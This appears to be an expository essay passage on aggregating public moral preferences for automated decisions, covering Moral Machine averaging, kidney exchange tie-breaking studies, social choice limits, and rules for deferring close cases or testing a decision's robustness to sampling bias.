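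Unrepresentative data make the shortfall worse. Suppose a minority makes up 30% of the population but only 10% of the sample, and the groups disagree in two thirds of cases. With averaging, the minority will win about 5% of disputes, compared with 21% if the sample were representative. Undercounting the minority by a factor of three therefore reduces its wins by a factor of more than four.

The obvious alternatives also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight would let the majority win every dispute in this two-group setting. Using the weights of one randomly chosen person would give the minority exactly its share on average, and nobody could gain by lying about their values. But this method ignores everyone else, and earlier economists objected that it leaves too much to chance.

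People may lie about their values when their reports are averaged. Feffer and colleagues prove that if people report their weights directly, the majority can always exaggerate enough to make the average point in its preferred direction. If the majority and minority reach a stable outcome, in which neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Most people who answer a survey about runaway cars probably don't exaggerate strategically, but an organized group with an interest in the resulting policy might.

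*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) considers rules that give groups influence in proportion to their size over a series of decisions. It applies voting rules to Moral Machine models of whole countries, with each country as a voter. A single model trained on the combined data performed much like approval voting, which the paper interprets as a bias toward majority opinion. It cautions that these results do not show that such models are fit for real applications.

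### Breaking ties between kidney patients

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gave survey answers a narrower role. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but medically incompatible donors trade donors with one another. An algorithm looks for the set of trades that gives the most patients a kidney. Several sets often tie, and the researchers used people's preferences only to choose among those. A preference for one kind of patient could therefore never reduce the number of transplants planned on a given day.

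The researchers first asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers which characteristics a kidney policy ought to consider. Age received 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, health-related behaviour 53 and 5, and unrelated health problems 44 and 9. The instructions had given age as an example, which the researchers say probably raised its count. They then gave each of the three characteristics two possible values, which produced eight patient profiles, and showed all 28 pairs of profiles to another 289 workers. The patients had either five alcoholic drinks a day or one a month before their diagnosis, and some had skin cancer in remission.

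The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the 8,092 pooled answers:

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, otherwise healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, otherwise healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, otherwise healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
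| 70, heavy drinker, otherwise healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The predicted probability that a respondent prefers one patient to another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of the two scores. The algorithm breaks ties by choosing the set of trades whose patients have the highest total score.

In 20 five-year simulations, the ordinary algorithm and the new one both matched about 62% of patients. The ordinary algorithm matched every profile at about that rate, but the new one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

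Noothigattu and colleagues criticized using these scores as measures of benefit. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, that does not mean saving the young patient is worth nine times as much. The size of the scores can matter in principle. One patient from the top of the table and one from the bottom total 1.003, which beats two patients with the second profile, who total 0.472. Freedman and colleagues tested this by replacing the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. With these numbers, the two second-profile patients would win narrowly. But the simulated results barely changed overall, so such combinations must rarely decide the outcome.

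In this system, errors in the scores matter mainly if they change the order of the profiles. The third and fourth profiles are fairly close. The model predicts that about 60% of respondents would choose the young heavy drinker over the old light drinker, yet the algorithm always chooses the young patient in a simple tie between them. With 289 respondents, the standard error of a 60% share is about 3 percentage points, so random error probably did not determine this order. But the respondents were 37 years old on average. If support for the young patient were more than ten points lower among the people the exchange serves, the order should be reversed. The algorithm would then repeatedly pass over old light drinkers whom the public would have put first, especially those with hard-to-match blood types.

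Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and advise against using its weights in a real exchange. They want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to help set the priorities, with expert advice on questions such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission.

In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) changed the method so that the majority would not win every tie. She fitted a normal distribution of weights to the same answers. Whenever a new patient and donor enter the simulated exchange, the computer draws a random set of weights from this distribution to rank the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. Recipients had a median rank of 3.24 out of eight with this method, compared with 3.66 with the fixed scores and 4.06 with no preferences.

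The comparison favours the new method by design, because the ranks come from the same random weights that only the new method is meant to satisfy. Those weights aren't the donor's or any other real person's, so a better rank doesn't mean that anyone was more satisfied with the outcome. The stronger argument for the method is that it doesn't turn a 60–40 split in opinion into a 100–0 split in decisions.

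Drawing weights at random also changes how errors in the data affect patients. Suppose the survey puts support for the young patient at 60% when the true figure is 45%. Fixed scores would send every tied kidney to the young patient, against the majority's preference. Random weights would send about 60% of them to the young patient instead of 45%. If the true figure were 75%, fixed scores would still choose the patient the majority prefers, but random weights would again be off by 15 points. Random weights therefore make systematic errors less drastic in close cases, but let them affect cases where a fixed ranking would have been right.

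### Choosing a rule is a moral choice

The methods above can turn the same answers into different decisions, so somebody has to choose between them. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this is itself a moral choice. Researchers often turn to aggregation because people disagree about which moral theory is right, and combining everyone's views seems to avoid having to pick one. But the designer must still decide who has a say, how to measure and weigh their views, and which rule to apply. Each of these choices can change the outcome, so each needs a moral justification. They conclude that aggregation moves the moral question into these design choices, where it is harder to see.

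The rule for combining values can determine whether a system removes the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a famous picture of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Removing it protects the child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Keeping it preserves the document and access to a public-domain image, but fails to protect the child's dignity. A rule that counts points in favour would keep the photograph, by two to one. A rule that rejects any option with a serious objection would reject both. This example combines values within one system, but combining the votes of many people poses the same problem.

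Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, does not single out one rule for the designer to use. Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more options, no method of ranking them satisfies all of a short list of reasonable conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and having no dictator. Designers can settle for weaker conditions, but Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, found many rules with desirable properties for automated ethical decisions, so requiring those properties narrows the choice but still leaves many rules.

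Even counting everyone equally is open to dispute. Baum and Slavkovik describe someone who considers nudity wrong and wants their phone to block it. A phone that followed the average view of all users would override its owner's values on a personal matter. In a hospital, a doctor's role might justify a veto that a passer-by should not have.

A developer can also adopt a voting rule without noticing. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that, under idealized conditions, tuning a chatbot on the usual reward scores makes it more likely to give replies that score highly under the Borda voting rule.

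In the national US kidney exchange, a committee sets the priorities. Freedman objects that its methods are opaque and exclude most participants, and the same objection would apply to a philosopher or engineer who wrote the rules alone. Aggregation can address this objection by giving every participant a say under a rule that anyone can inspect. Noothigattu and colleagues add that it produces an answer even where ethicists disagree, though they would use it only after technical and legal constraints had failed to settle the matter. They also cite an argument by Conitzer and others that a group's combined judgment may be morally better than any individual's because personal mistakes cancel out.

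Baum and Slavkovik's argument shows that a vote is not neutral, but a vote could still be fairer than the alternatives. They do not reject aggregation, and their argument applies equally to a committee, which also has to decide whom to listen to and how to settle disagreements. The argument about mistakes is weaker, because it fails for any prejudice that most voters share.

The democratic argument is also harder to apply to the Moral Machine than to aggregation in general. Its visitors took part in a study of moral judgment, not a choice of policy for cars, and they had no say in the rule that would combine their answers. A process in which people know what they are deciding would have a better claim to be democratic. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining in-depth interviews with citizens' assemblies, and Feffer and colleagues also recommend debate between people with conflicting values.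 But Keswani and colleagues warn that no combined model can represent a population if the models of its members are inaccurate.

### Reporting the split

A system that gives advice can report how opinion is divided instead of giving a verdict. In the example of a parent reading a teenager's private messages, it could tell the user that 55% of people consider this wrong. If the true figure is 45%, the number is ten points off, but the user still learns that people disagree.

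The user still needs to know whose opinions the figure describes. A note that most of the annotators were young would be more informative than a margin of error, which doesn't account for that bias. A car or a kidney exchange also can't just report a figure, because it has to choose one action.

### Deferring close decisions

A system can instead leave close cases to a person. Suppose it acts only if the estimated gap is larger than one standard error, and defers otherwise. With the true gap of 0.2 from the first example, in which A is better, the results would be:

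| Quality of the data | Chooses A | Defers | Chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error 0.2, no systematic error | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Standard error 0.2, systematic error of −0.3 | 7% | 62% | 31% |
| Standard error 0.05, no systematic error | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Standard error 0.05, systematic error of −0.3 | 0.1% | 16% | 84% |

The rule works well against random error, reducing the chance of a wrong decision from 16% to 2%. When the error is systematic, the rule performs worse with a larger dataset. The standard error shrinks but the estimate stays on the wrong side of zero, so the system defers less often and chooses the wrong option more often.

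A standard error measures only how much an estimate would vary between samples collected in the same way, so it cannot reflect an error that those samples all share. A model's predicted probabilities have the same limitation. If nearly all annotators condemn an act that divides the wider population, a model trained on their labels will assign a probability close to 1 that the act is wrong, and that probability will give no reason to defer.

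One remedy is to base the threshold on the largest systematic error that seems plausible. If the designers think their survey could be off by 0.3, the system should defer whenever the estimated gap is smaller than 0.3 plus an allowance for random error. If gaps have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the system would defer in at least 24% of cases. The 0.3 has to come from outside the dataset, for instance from a comparison with a better sample.

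Deferring a decision also requires a person to make it and time to consult them, and there is no time when a car's brakes have failed. Even when there is time, the person consulted also favors some values over others. A reviewer who resembles the original annotators will tend to repeat their errors, so it would make more sense to consult people whom the data represent poorly.

### Testing whether a decision survives

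Designers can also check a decision by changing the assumptions behind it. If the sample may have the wrong mix of groups, they can reweight the answers, refit the model and see whether it still chooses the same option. In the example with the gap of s − 0.4, the sample favoured A because the first group made up half of it, but the decision changes when that group's share drops below 40%. If census data put the share at 30%, the designers know that the sample led to the wrong option. If they know only that the share is between 30% and 45%, they cannot tell which option the population favours, however small the standard error.

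Other decisions are much safer. If one group favours A by 1.2 and the other by 0.1, no reweighting of the two groups can make B win. A designer could run this test on thousands of typical cases before using a system, then have it defer only in the kinds of case where the decision depends on the groups' weights.

Reweighting has the same limits here as in survey analysis, so a decision can stay the same under every reweighting of the data and still be wrong. Designers can partly make up for this by testing other assumptions, such as the choice rule, the aggregation method and the wording of the questions. For example, a preference for saving women would hold under most reweightings of Bigman and Gray's two-option survey, but not in their version with an option for equal treatment.
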